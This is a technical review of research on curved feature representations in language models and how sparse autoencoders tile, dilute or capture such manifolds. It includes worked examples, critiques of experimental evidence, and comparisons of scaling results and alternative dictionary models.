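A linear readout can single out a middle value of a quantity if the model stores that quantity along a curve instead of a line. Suppose that a year z between 0 and 99 lies on a line. A linear probe can then detect late years or early years, but it cannot respond most strongly to the year 50. If the model instead stores the pair (z, z²), a curve in a plane, the linear readout 100z − z² peaks at exactly 50. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*,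 make this argument for polynomials of any degree. Each extra power takes another dimension, so a one-dimensional quantity may occupy many. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same trade-off for counts. A separate dimension for each of N values would be wasteful, and one dimension would not separate the values well enough.

Modell and colleagues also ask what distances along such a curve mean. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, for example the number of days between two dates, and represent each value by a vector of length one. Their assumption is that nearby values have a cosine similarity g(d²), where g is a smooth decreasing function. Since a vector's similarity to itself is 1, the squared distance between two nearby vectors is

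2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

Every short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values. Adding up the steps gives their theorem that path lengths on the curve equal path lengths between the values multiplied by this constant.

They tested this on years in GPT-2 small. The years lay along the curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances along it were not proportional to the number of years. They did match distances on the scale log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. GPT-2 came out in 2019, which makes the scale plausible, but they chose it after the simpler one had failed. They also tested colours and dates, using embeddings from a separate OpenAI model and not activations inside a language model. The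 evidence was weak for colours and good for dates.

### Curves that the method draws

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) claim that curved features are ubiquitous. They wrote templates in which one word varies along a continuous concept, such as age, temperature, day or colour, and ran principal component analysis on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each concept produced a curve or curved surface. Colours, for example, formed a bowl with hue varying around it.

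But this procedure would give curves for almost any ordered concept. The template holds everything else fixed, so the main components have to reflect the variable the researchers chose. Suppose also that the activation takes a random step in thousands of dimensions each time the variable rises by one, so that the only structure is that neighbouring values have similar activations. A standard calculation shows that the k-th principal component then traces about k half-waves of a cosine and holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Plotting the first two components gives a parabola, and adding the third gives a twisting curve. The first six components hold 91 percent of the variance, close to the 95 percent for Claude's character counts. A smooth curve in a few components is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond similarity between neighbouring values.

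A probe trained to find a circle can succeed with even less structure in the activations, because a linear map can send seven linearly independent directions to any chosen points, including seven points in order around a circle. The weekday intervention helps distinguish a circular representation from seven separate directions. If the model had a separate perpendicular direction for each day and read each with its own probe, the circle's plane would contain only two of the six dimensions in which the days differ. Replacing the activation in that plane would then have about a third of the effect of replacing the whole activation, but Engels and colleagues obtained nearly the whole effect this way in early layers.

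A plot can leave out components that matter. Modell and colleagues found that Mistral's flat circles for days and months also vary along a third component. Some curves have no causal effect. Engels and colleagues cite one example, an earlier U-shaped pattern for numbers in GPT-2, which had been shown only for one kind of prompt.

Several causal tests guard against such artefacts, though each rules out a different one:

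| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace and compare with a random one of equal size | The model ignores the subspace | The shape within the subspace |
| Patch in the fitted shape and average out everything else | Information outside the shape does the work | Other shapes with the same values |
| Fit the same formula to shuffled values | The formula is flexible enough to fit anything | A different formula might fit better |
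| Move to points between known values or off the curve | The values are separate points with nothing between them | Behaviour in ordinary text |

As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to numbers in random order, and it had no causal effect. When they fitted the numbers in their correct order, values left out of the fit fell in the expected places.

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama from the average activation for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly for days, temperatures and colour names. This shows that the model uses the region between the averages, but the change would also be smooth if Wednesday and Thursday had unrelated directions, since steering would gradually weaken one and strengthen the other. A path from Wednesday to Friday is more informative, because its midpoint points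 towards Thursday if the days lie on a circle, but is half Wednesday and half Friday if they have separate directions.

Engels and colleagues found that at layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday on the circle of days of the week, and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday. They only plotted these activations and did not test whether the model used the intermediate positions.

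### Onion representations

These results are all compatible with additivity, since a point on a circle or helix is still a single vector that can be added to others. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found an encoding that is harder to reconcile with linear representation in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

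The smallest networks stored each token's position in its magnitude. Suppose that token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and positions 1, 2 and 3 have strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To read the sequence stored as (1.01, 0.1), the network finds the dominant token, A, outputs it and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B dominates, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. No direction or subspace holds "the token in position 2".

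They tested three accounts by editing one or more stored tokens and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The edit used a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, or a change in strength, as in the example. The table gives the share of edits that worked.

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
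| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The networks with 48 and 64 dimensions had only the onion code. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, far more than these networks have dimensions. Larger networks had room for linear codes and used them. The onion edit still worked on the larger networks, probably because their gates also close in order, and a change in strength can have a similar effect.

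The onion representation is still a sum of vectors, but it breaks the rule that a feature's strength changes only how much of it is present. Multiplying the vector for A in position 1 by 0.1 gives the vector for A in position 2, which means something else. In the simplified example, a sparse autoencoder with one latent per symbol would reconstruct every activation exactly with at most nine active latents, so reconstruction error cannot detect this kind of code. The latents would look like clean detectors for A and B, but the digits of their strengths would encode the order of the tokens.

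Nobody appears to have found an onion code in a language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the published counterexamples, and the only onion code among them is in these recurrent networks. The counterexamples from transformers are mostly circles and spirals. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion codes, since they too must compress many features into few dimensions, but they did not test this. They also concede that the code suits memorising a sequence in order, but not storage that a model must access in any order. A transformer needs it less because attention can read from earlier tokens.

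### What "linear" means

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), replied to the work on circles by separating two ideas in the original hypothesis. The first is that each feature has one dimension. The second is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that different features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. He considers linearity much more important. In his view, most interpretability work can adapt if some features are multi-dimensional, but if features don't add and scale, it is "back to the drawing board".

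On this definition a circle of weekdays is linear. Each day is a ray from the origin, and moving outwards along it makes the day more strongly present without changing which day it is. Engels and colleagues agree and say that they call their features non-linear only because the subspace has more than one dimension. Modell and colleagues write the multi-dimensional version as

x = ρ₁v₁(x) + ρ₂v₂(x) + …

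where ρᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ(x) is a unit vector that may move around within the feature's own subspace. If every vᵢ stays fixed, this is the ordinary hypothesis.

The choice of feature can also determine whether a representation is linear. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, which suggested a non-linear code, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. Otherwise, someone can answer any counterexample by redefining the feature. Lewis Smith made a similar complaint in the discussion under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, saying that people often defend the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature"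 vaguer.

Olah's reply shows that circles and helices are not evidence against additivity. It does not provide evidence for additivity, because the experiments above mostly replace or delete one feature without testing whether that feature contributes the same vector regardless of which other features are active. The best support for additivity is the weekday plane from Mistral's autoencoder, which worked on the arithmetic task even though the autoencoder's latents were trained without it. This result also supports a version of the fixed dictionary in which each feature has a fixed subspace instead of a fixed direction.

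The reply drops the autoencoder's requirement that each feature have one direction. Features can still be sparse, but L0 no longer counts them, because one point on a circle may need two or more active latents. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priors in Time* that if too few latents are allowed to be active for the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, even nearby points activate different sets of latents. The reply has no bearing on whether the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is noise.

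Olah notes that a multi-dimensional feature is something like "an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features", with no ray more basic than the others. Counting each ray as a separate feature would keep every feature one-dimensional, but the dictionary would then be infinitely wide, and a sparse code is informative only if its dictionary has a limited width.

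## What a sparse dictionary does with curved features

A sparse autoencoder has only a limited number of latents to represent the infinitely many directions in a circle. It can learn to cover the circle in several ways, which use different amounts of width and L0. These may reconstruct the circle equally well, but some make it hard to notice.

### The circle worked by hand

Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, so their variance is 1. Four latents with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reproduce every point exactly, and no point needs more than two of them. For example, the point at 30 degrees is (1, 0) at strength 0.87 plus (0, 1) at strength 0.5. The dictionary includes both directions along each axis because latents cannot have negative strengths.

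If only one latent can be active and n latents are spread evenly around the circle, each point lies at an angle φ of at most π/n from its nearest latent. The best strength for that latent is cos φ, which leaves an error of length sin φ. The average of sin²φ is about (π/n)²/3, so doubling the number of latents divides the squared error by about four.

Two neighbouring active latents reproduce any point exactly, however many latents (n) there are, but their total strength depends on n and averages about 1 + (π/n)²/3.

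| Latents on the circle | Squared error, one active | Average total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 1.003 |

Extra latents therefore lower the loss under either kind of sparsity constraint. An L1 penalty is proportional to the total activation, which falls as the latents get closer together around the circle, even though four latents already reconstruct it exactly. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so an autoencoder that uses one for the circle instead of two can use the other for a different feature.

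Bhalla and colleagues name these solutions. An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, as the four latents do here. It *tiles* the manifold if each latent is active on only one region. They call the cleanest case *shattering*, where only one of the sixteen latents is active at a time. In *dilution*, many latents overlap. If four of the sixteen are active at each point, many combinations of strengths reproduce the point equally well, and no small group reconstructs the whole circle. All of these solutions can have a low reconstruction error, so the error can't be used to tell which one the autoencoder has learned.

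### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear representation hypothesis to what they call an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where only a few features are active, mᵢ is a position on the manifold of feature i, and fᵢ turns that position into a vector. They do not claim that language models satisfy this description, but use it as a setting in which they can prove things.

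The theorem assumes that a manifold spans k dimensions, that the dictionary contains k latents spanning exactly the same space, and that the reconstruction error on the manifold is small. It also assumes that the dictionary's coherence, the largest dot product between two latents, is below 1/(2k − 1). An idealised encoder that picks latents one at a time then captures the manifold with an error of the same order. The same coherence condition guaranteed unique sparse codes in the discussion of disentanglement. For a circle, k is 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3.

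This condition rules out dictionaries that tile a circle. With sixteen latents around the circle, for example, neighbours have a dot product of 0.92, which is too high. The theorem shows that a capturing dictionary will produce good codes if training finds one, but it gives no reason to expect that training will. It also covers only one manifold at a time. When four features of two or three dimensions each are active together, a similar guarantee for their sum needs a coherence of about 0.05.

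The theorem also allows negative strengths. Ordinary latents cannot have them, so two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, and a circle centred on the origin requires at least three.

Some autoencoders describe an activation as a weighted average of landmark points, with weights that sum to one. Landmarks suit a single curve well, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that they can't separate manifolds that are added together. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, each landmark has to represent one combination, such as "Monday and red", and lies far from the weekday circle. Seven days and twelve colours would take 84 landmarks, compared with 19 directions in an ordinary tiling.

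### The sweep over sparsity

To see when autoencoders capture manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and segments. They made six variants of each kind and placed the 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points on four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25.

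For each shape, they selected the n latents whose directions best fit it, switched off the rest and measured how much of the shape's variance the selected latents explained. At low k, unrelated shapes shared latents. At intermediate k, a compact group of latents covered each shape. At high k, many redundant latents were active on each point.

The best k is less clear. The capture score peaked near k = 4, but the groups of latents were most distinct at k of about 8 to 16. An exact code needs roughly one active latent per dimension. The shapes average about 2.6 dimensions (counting a segment as one-dimensional), so four active shapes need 10 or 11 latents, which fits the 8 to 16 range better. At k = 4 the autoencoder has only one latent per active shape, too few to capture most of them exactly.

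The score may also underestimate how well a dictionary captures a curved feature. The perfect four-latent code for the circle uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites. The selection procedure removes each chosen direction from what remains to be explained, so once it has chosen (1, 0) and (0, 1), nothing is left for their opposites to explain. Those two latents alone miss half of the circle's variance, so a dictionary that captures the circle exactly can still score 0.5 with two latents.

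The test is also easier than a language model in one way. The 48 shapes have 126 dimensions in total, so they could be arranged to fit into the 128 available without superposition.

### Years, days and colours in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained 25 autoencoders of five standard types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance, which by their own figures was 16 of the 25. The test concepts included days, years, ages, temperatures and colours.

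As they switched on more latents for a concept, the variance explained grew, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the concept spans. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. This is plausible, but the result is an average over concepts and architectures, and the selection procedure has the weakness just described. They list the geometry of temperature, age, formality and sentence length as a line, so the average includes several concepts that need not be curved.

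Plots of single latents give more direct evidence of tiling. For days of the week, different latents dominated in different regions of the space around the circle. For years, individual latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges of years, much as a neuron in the visual cortex responds to a range of edge angles.

Most of the autoencoders also had latents that became active every ten years and seemed to track the last digit. These latents may be detecting the token for that digit rather than tiling a single curve. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1987 probably reaches it as "198" and "7", and the researchers took the activation at the last token.

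### Finding the groups

If a feature is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find the group without knowing the feature in advance. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model is

p(s) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ then measures whether latents i and j are active together more or less often than expected given the other latents. The researchers fit the model and group latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. They predict positive couplings under capture, negative couplings under shattering and a mixture under dilution.

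These signs may be misleading on real autoencoders. In the four-latent code for the circle, each latent is often active with its two perpendicular neighbours but never with its opposite. Four of the six pairs have positive couplings and two have negative ones. The average sign is 1/3, so this code would fail a strict threshold for capture.

They compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the three best for each of colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given another separated the three groups most clearly. The cosine similarity of decoder directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find circles in GPT-2, separated them less clearly. Which measure works probably depends on how finely the latents divide the curve. With 16 latents evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.92 and are easy to group,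 but with four, the similarity is 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposite latents.

When applied to a whole autoencoder, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had labelled, for degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The researchers did not test whether the model uses this last group, so it remains a hypothesis. They regard the whole approach as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the couplings less clear.

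### Do manifolds explain unstable latents and weak steering?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain two known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Different training runs produce different latents, and changing a single latent often fails to steer a model reliably.

The circle supports the argument about training runs in the same way as the pairs of dense latents. The four latents can rotate together by any angle without changing the reconstruction. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the average L1 penalty doesn't change either. Even for the seven weekdays, the penalty varies by less than 0.3 percent in either direction, so training runs with different initial weights could learn different sets of latents.

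The evidence from real models is indirect. Bhalla and colleagues compared their autoencoders with one another and found that the decoder directions matched poorly but the codes for points on a given manifold matched well. They don't describe any runs that differ only in seed, so the poor match could come from differences between architectures. The good match is unsurprising, because any two codes that reconstruct the same curve accurately must preserve its shape.

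Manifolds also can't fully explain why separately trained autoencoders disagree. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on data with no curves, made of exact sums of 40 random directions, and separate copies still shared few active latents. A better test would train one architecture from many seeds and check whether the disagreement is concentrated in groups of latents that tile a manifold.

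Suppose that each weekday has its own latent on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154. Steering a Monday activation by adding the Thursday latent at strength 1 gives a vector at 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, with a length of only 0.45. Adding more of the Thursday latent would bring the angle close to Thursday's, but would make the vector several times longer than normal. Replacing Monday's contribution with Thursday's would avoid both problems.

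Whether this happens in practice is an open question. The paper's steering experiments did not compare single latents with groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering. Some of those baselines also add a single fixed vector, so leaving the manifold cannot be the only reason latents steer poorly.

### How latents divide among features

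Tiling matters most if it uses up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the average loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

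where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature. Absorption and superposition both violate these assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, giving a feature more than one latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The best dictionary of N latents then has one latent for each of the N most common features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss that adding more latents could still remove falls as N^−α.

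A manifold can keep using more latents. Suppose that L(n) is proportional to n^−β for every feature. When latents are divided optimally among the features, moving one latent to a different feature doesn't reduce the loss. The number of latents given to feature i, nᵢ, is then proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). If β is less than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all features is finite, so a few common features take up most of the latents, however wide the dictionary is.

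| | β above α | β below α |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls as | N^−α | N^−β |
| Number of features found grows as | N | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Extra latents mostly go to | rarer features | features that already have latents |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the most common feature receives about a third of all latents and the ten most common receive about 70 percent. A dictionary ten times wider finds only five times as many features.

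A single manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. With α = 0.5 and β far below it, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. A β of about 0.05 reproduces these numbers.

The answer depends on the values of α and β in practice. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on single artificial manifolds. When the points lay on the surface of a sphere in several dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. When the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which formed the same opposite pairs that captured the circle. Michaud and colleagues consider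 this second case more realistic, since a real feature can vary in strength, and call it probably the strongest argument against the problem.

The encoder may cause the plateau. A ReLU latent is active when the input's dot product with the latent's direction exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold restricts a latent to points within 22.5 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1. At radius 2 the same latent is active up to 62 degrees away, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. A fixed threshold therefore can't keep a latent to the same range of angles at every radius. Without a threshold, each latent is active on half the plane, and adding more such latents around a circle leaves the average L1 penalty at 1.27.

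TopK has no fixed threshold, so if an activation doubles in length, the latents' values roughly double and the same latents stay active. A TopK autoencoder could therefore tile a feature of varying strength. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders on these shapes, and both have fixed thresholds. In the weekday plots from Llama, Bhalla and colleagues similarly saw TopK latents divide the space by angle and L1 latents divide it along straight boundaries.

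The estimate of α is harder to trust. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by frequency and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes. They read these as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would put α between −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive β would exceed that, so manifolds would not take over the dictionary. Neither reading is secure, because latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies, and L0 would grow without limit if a slope this shallow continued indefinitely. A second estimate, from the scaling laws of language models, is 0.07 to 0.34, but Michaud and colleagues call that approach highly speculative.

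They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. When 26 or more latents tile a circle, each has a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In some dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour that close. In the one they examined in detail, all of those neighbours were dead. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters, and might be left over from attempted tiling during training.

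This is evidence against fine tiling of circles, but much weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds. Ten thousand latents scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.93 with their nearest neighbours, so the check would miss tiling on the spheres that took up the most latents in the experiments. Michaud and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether real autoencoders have this problem.

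### Predicting the scaling of each layer

If curved features slow an autoencoder's progress, reconstruction error should fall more slowly with width at layers whose activations are more curved. Zaher and colleagues tested this on the 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders to which they had fitted scaling laws, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. They estimated four properties of each layer from 50,000 activations:

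- Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which activations vary locally. The estimate uses the ratio between the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours. If activations vary locally in d dimensions, the farther neighbour is more than twice as far away with probability 2^−d.
- Multi-scale curvature compares a point's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest. It measures how much more of the variance falls outside a flat approximation in the larger group.
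- Tangent variation measures how much the flat approximation turns between neighbouring points.
- Heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

In both models, layers with greater curvature had smaller width exponents. Curvature alone explained 98 percent of the variance in the exponent across layers in the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model.

Curvature and dimension both change smoothly with depth, so they might only be proxies for a layer's position. Zaher and colleagues tested this by comparing them with functions of depth. They held out a block of neighbouring layers, dropped the layer on each side of it, and predicted the block's exponents from the remaining layers. The table gives R² for a fit to all layers and for the held-out blocks. A negative R² means the prediction is less accurate than using the average exponent.

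| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

This comparison favors curvature, because the polynomial has to extrapolate into the missing block, which polynomials do badly, while the researchers measure curvature at the held-out layers themselves. Any property that changes along with the exponent would have the same advantage, even if it had nothing to do with curvature. When the researchers fitted depth with a flexible spline, geometry did not predict the remaining variance. Depth also did not predict what remained after they fitted geometry. The spline left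 only about 1 percent of the variance unexplained, so there was little for either to predict.

The curvature measure may also respond to something other than curvature. It fits a flat approximation with about as many directions as the estimated intrinsic dimension, which is 15 to 26 at the layers where it is reported. Suppose the activations were Gaussian noise in thousands of dimensions, which is flat. Twenty directions would cover most of the variance among 30 neighbours, because there are so few of them, but much less of the variance among 200. By a rough calculation, the measure would be near 0.3 instead of 0. A layer with a large dense component could therefore look curved and also be hard for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct.

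### Separating dimension from curvature

In Gemma, dimension and curvature increase together, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied the two independently. The manifolds had between 4 and 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. Thirteen were exactly flat, and the rest were curved by different amounts. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on each manifold, at five widths from 256 to 4,096.

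The analysis covered the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, because 32 active latents can directly follow the bending of manifolds with fewer dimensions. Dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variance in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. At the largest width, curvature explained 51 percent of the variance in error and dimension explained 23 percent. The autoencoders reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. This experiment used the true dimension and curvature, whereas the Gemma analysis used estimates. The results therefore support the idea that geometry affects scaling, but they do not validate the estimates for real layers.

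Zaher and colleagues suggest that curvature raises the error floor, and in an appendix they argue that some error would remain even at unlimited width if k, the number of active latents, is small. The circle is a counterexample to the appendix argument. With one active latent, k is below the limit they give, yet the error is (π/n)²/3, which goes to zero as the number of latents n grows. The same is true of any smooth manifold, because a wide enough dictionary has a latent close to every point.

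The synthetic results fit an explanation without a floor. Suppose that n latents cover a d-dimensional manifold and enough neighbours are active to follow its tangent plane. The spacing between latents shrinks as n^(−1/d), and the distance from the plane to the manifold is proportional to the curvature times the squared spacing. The squared error is then proportional to

curvature² · n^(−4/d)

so dimension sets how fast the error falls and curvature sets its level at any given width, as the experiment found. The exponent would be 0.27 for 15 dimensions and 0.15 for 26, so halving the error would take a dictionary about 13 or 90 times wider. An activation is a sum of many features, so these figures are only a guide. But they show how a curved feature could produce something that looks like a floor at every width anyone can afford to train.

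The paper's main text is more cautious than its appendix and leaves open whether the error persists at unlimited width. The Gemma data cannot settle the question, because most layers have only two widths. For those layers, the exponent is the slope of a line through two points, which can be calculated whether or not the error has a floor.

In each model, a floor could be fitted at only three layers, and the floors at those layers had the same order as dimension and curvature. Random orderings would match in both models about once in 36 attempts, so this is suggestive evidence at best. The widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, were also trained on only 16 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what Gao and colleagues' convergence rule implies, so part of the fitted floor may be due to undertraining. All of this evidence comes from two models in one family, and their neighbouring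 layers are so alike that 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent observations.

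## Fitting models with assumptions other than plain sparsity

A dictionary of single directions can reproduce a curved feature and still be a poor description of it. Researchers can test for this by fitting the same activations with a model that makes a different assumption. If that model describes the activations better with the same number of parameters and active units, plain sparsity is a poor match.

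### What makes the comparison fair

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching the average number of active latents, the training data and the method of inserting reconstructions into the language model when comparing models. The choice of baseline also affects the result. When Lubana and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU version explained 69 percent of the variance on web text and the BatchTopK version 79 percent, so a new model that explained 75 percent would beat only the ReLU version.

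The budget is harder to match when the units differ in size. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) divide 24,576 decoder directions into 4,096 groups of six and activate 20 groups per token. They compare this with ordinary autoencoders that have 24,576 latents, 120 of them active. Both have the same number of directions and use 120 activation strengths per token. But there are about 2¹⁰⁸⁹ possible sets of 120 latents and only about 2¹⁷⁹ possible sets of 20 groups.

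This biases comparisons of reconstruction error against the grouped model. If latents could be negative, an ordinary dictionary could reproduce any code of the grouped model, so with perfect training the grouped model could at best match the ordinary dictionary's error. One alternative is to give both models the same number of bits. With four bits per strength, the ordinary code takes about 1,570 bits per token. With that many bits, the grouped model could activate 40 to 50 groups instead of 20, depending on whether signs need an extra bit.

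### The shape each encoder can pick out

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the choice of encoder is already an assumption about the data. An encoder first computes a vector v, one number per latent, from the activation. They show that the common nonlinearities then replace v with the nearest point in some fixed set S, or do something built from such projections:

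z = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S is the set of vectors with no negative entries. For TopK, S is the set of vectors with no negative entries and at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which determines which latents are on.

The set S determines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete with each other, so each is active in a region shaped roughly like a pyramid with its tip at the centre. They suit concepts that differ in angle and need about the same number of latents. An autoencoder can still reconstruct concepts with other shapes, but no single latent will match them.

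To test this, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. Some clusters were near the centre, surrounded by others. If a cluster lies inside a triangle formed by three others, any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one of the three. The researchers scored each latent by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents scored somewhat poorly on both.

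Their alternative, SpaDE, compares the activation x with a set of landmark points Wᵢ. It sets vᵢ = −λ‖x − Wᵢ‖² and gets the code by projecting v onto the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 to three landmarks, the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Distant landmarks get a value of zero, and the number of nonzero values can vary between inputs. SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 on both clusters.

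A second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other three designs used more latents for the larger clusters, and at one setting the number SpaDE used matched each cluster's dimension almost exactly. This shows the value of letting L0 vary between inputs, but it isn't evidence that the larger clusters have a sparse code, because a cluster that varies in 126 of 128 dimensions needs a dense one.

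The advantage persisted on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where SpaDE had a perfect detector for each part of speech. It also had perfect detectors for some of the ten image classes in a test on the vision model DINOv2. But the concepts in both tests are mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a language-model activation may encode a topic, a language and a position at once. Because SpaDE's weights sum to one, it would need a landmark for every combination, like the landmark autoencoders in the previous section. It keeps sparsity but loses the additivity that lets a dictionary represent many combinations with few entries.

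### Groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi keep additivity and change the unit. Their method, SASA, gives each group k an encoder Eₖ and a decoder Dₖ with six columns. It keeps the groups whose codes have the greatest length and minimises

mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · sum over groups of ‖DₖEₖ‖*

The penalty is the low-rank one from robust principal component analysis, and it encourages a group to use fewer dimensions than it has.

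They also prove a lower bound on the number of single directions needed to represent a feature that spans d dimensions. If at most k directions may be active at once, and the error may be at most a fraction ε of the feature's length, the dictionary needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) directions. For a six-dimensional feature and an error of 10 percent, that is about 100,000 directions with one active, 100 with two and 10 with three, ignoring a constant factor. Six directions are enough if all six can be active.

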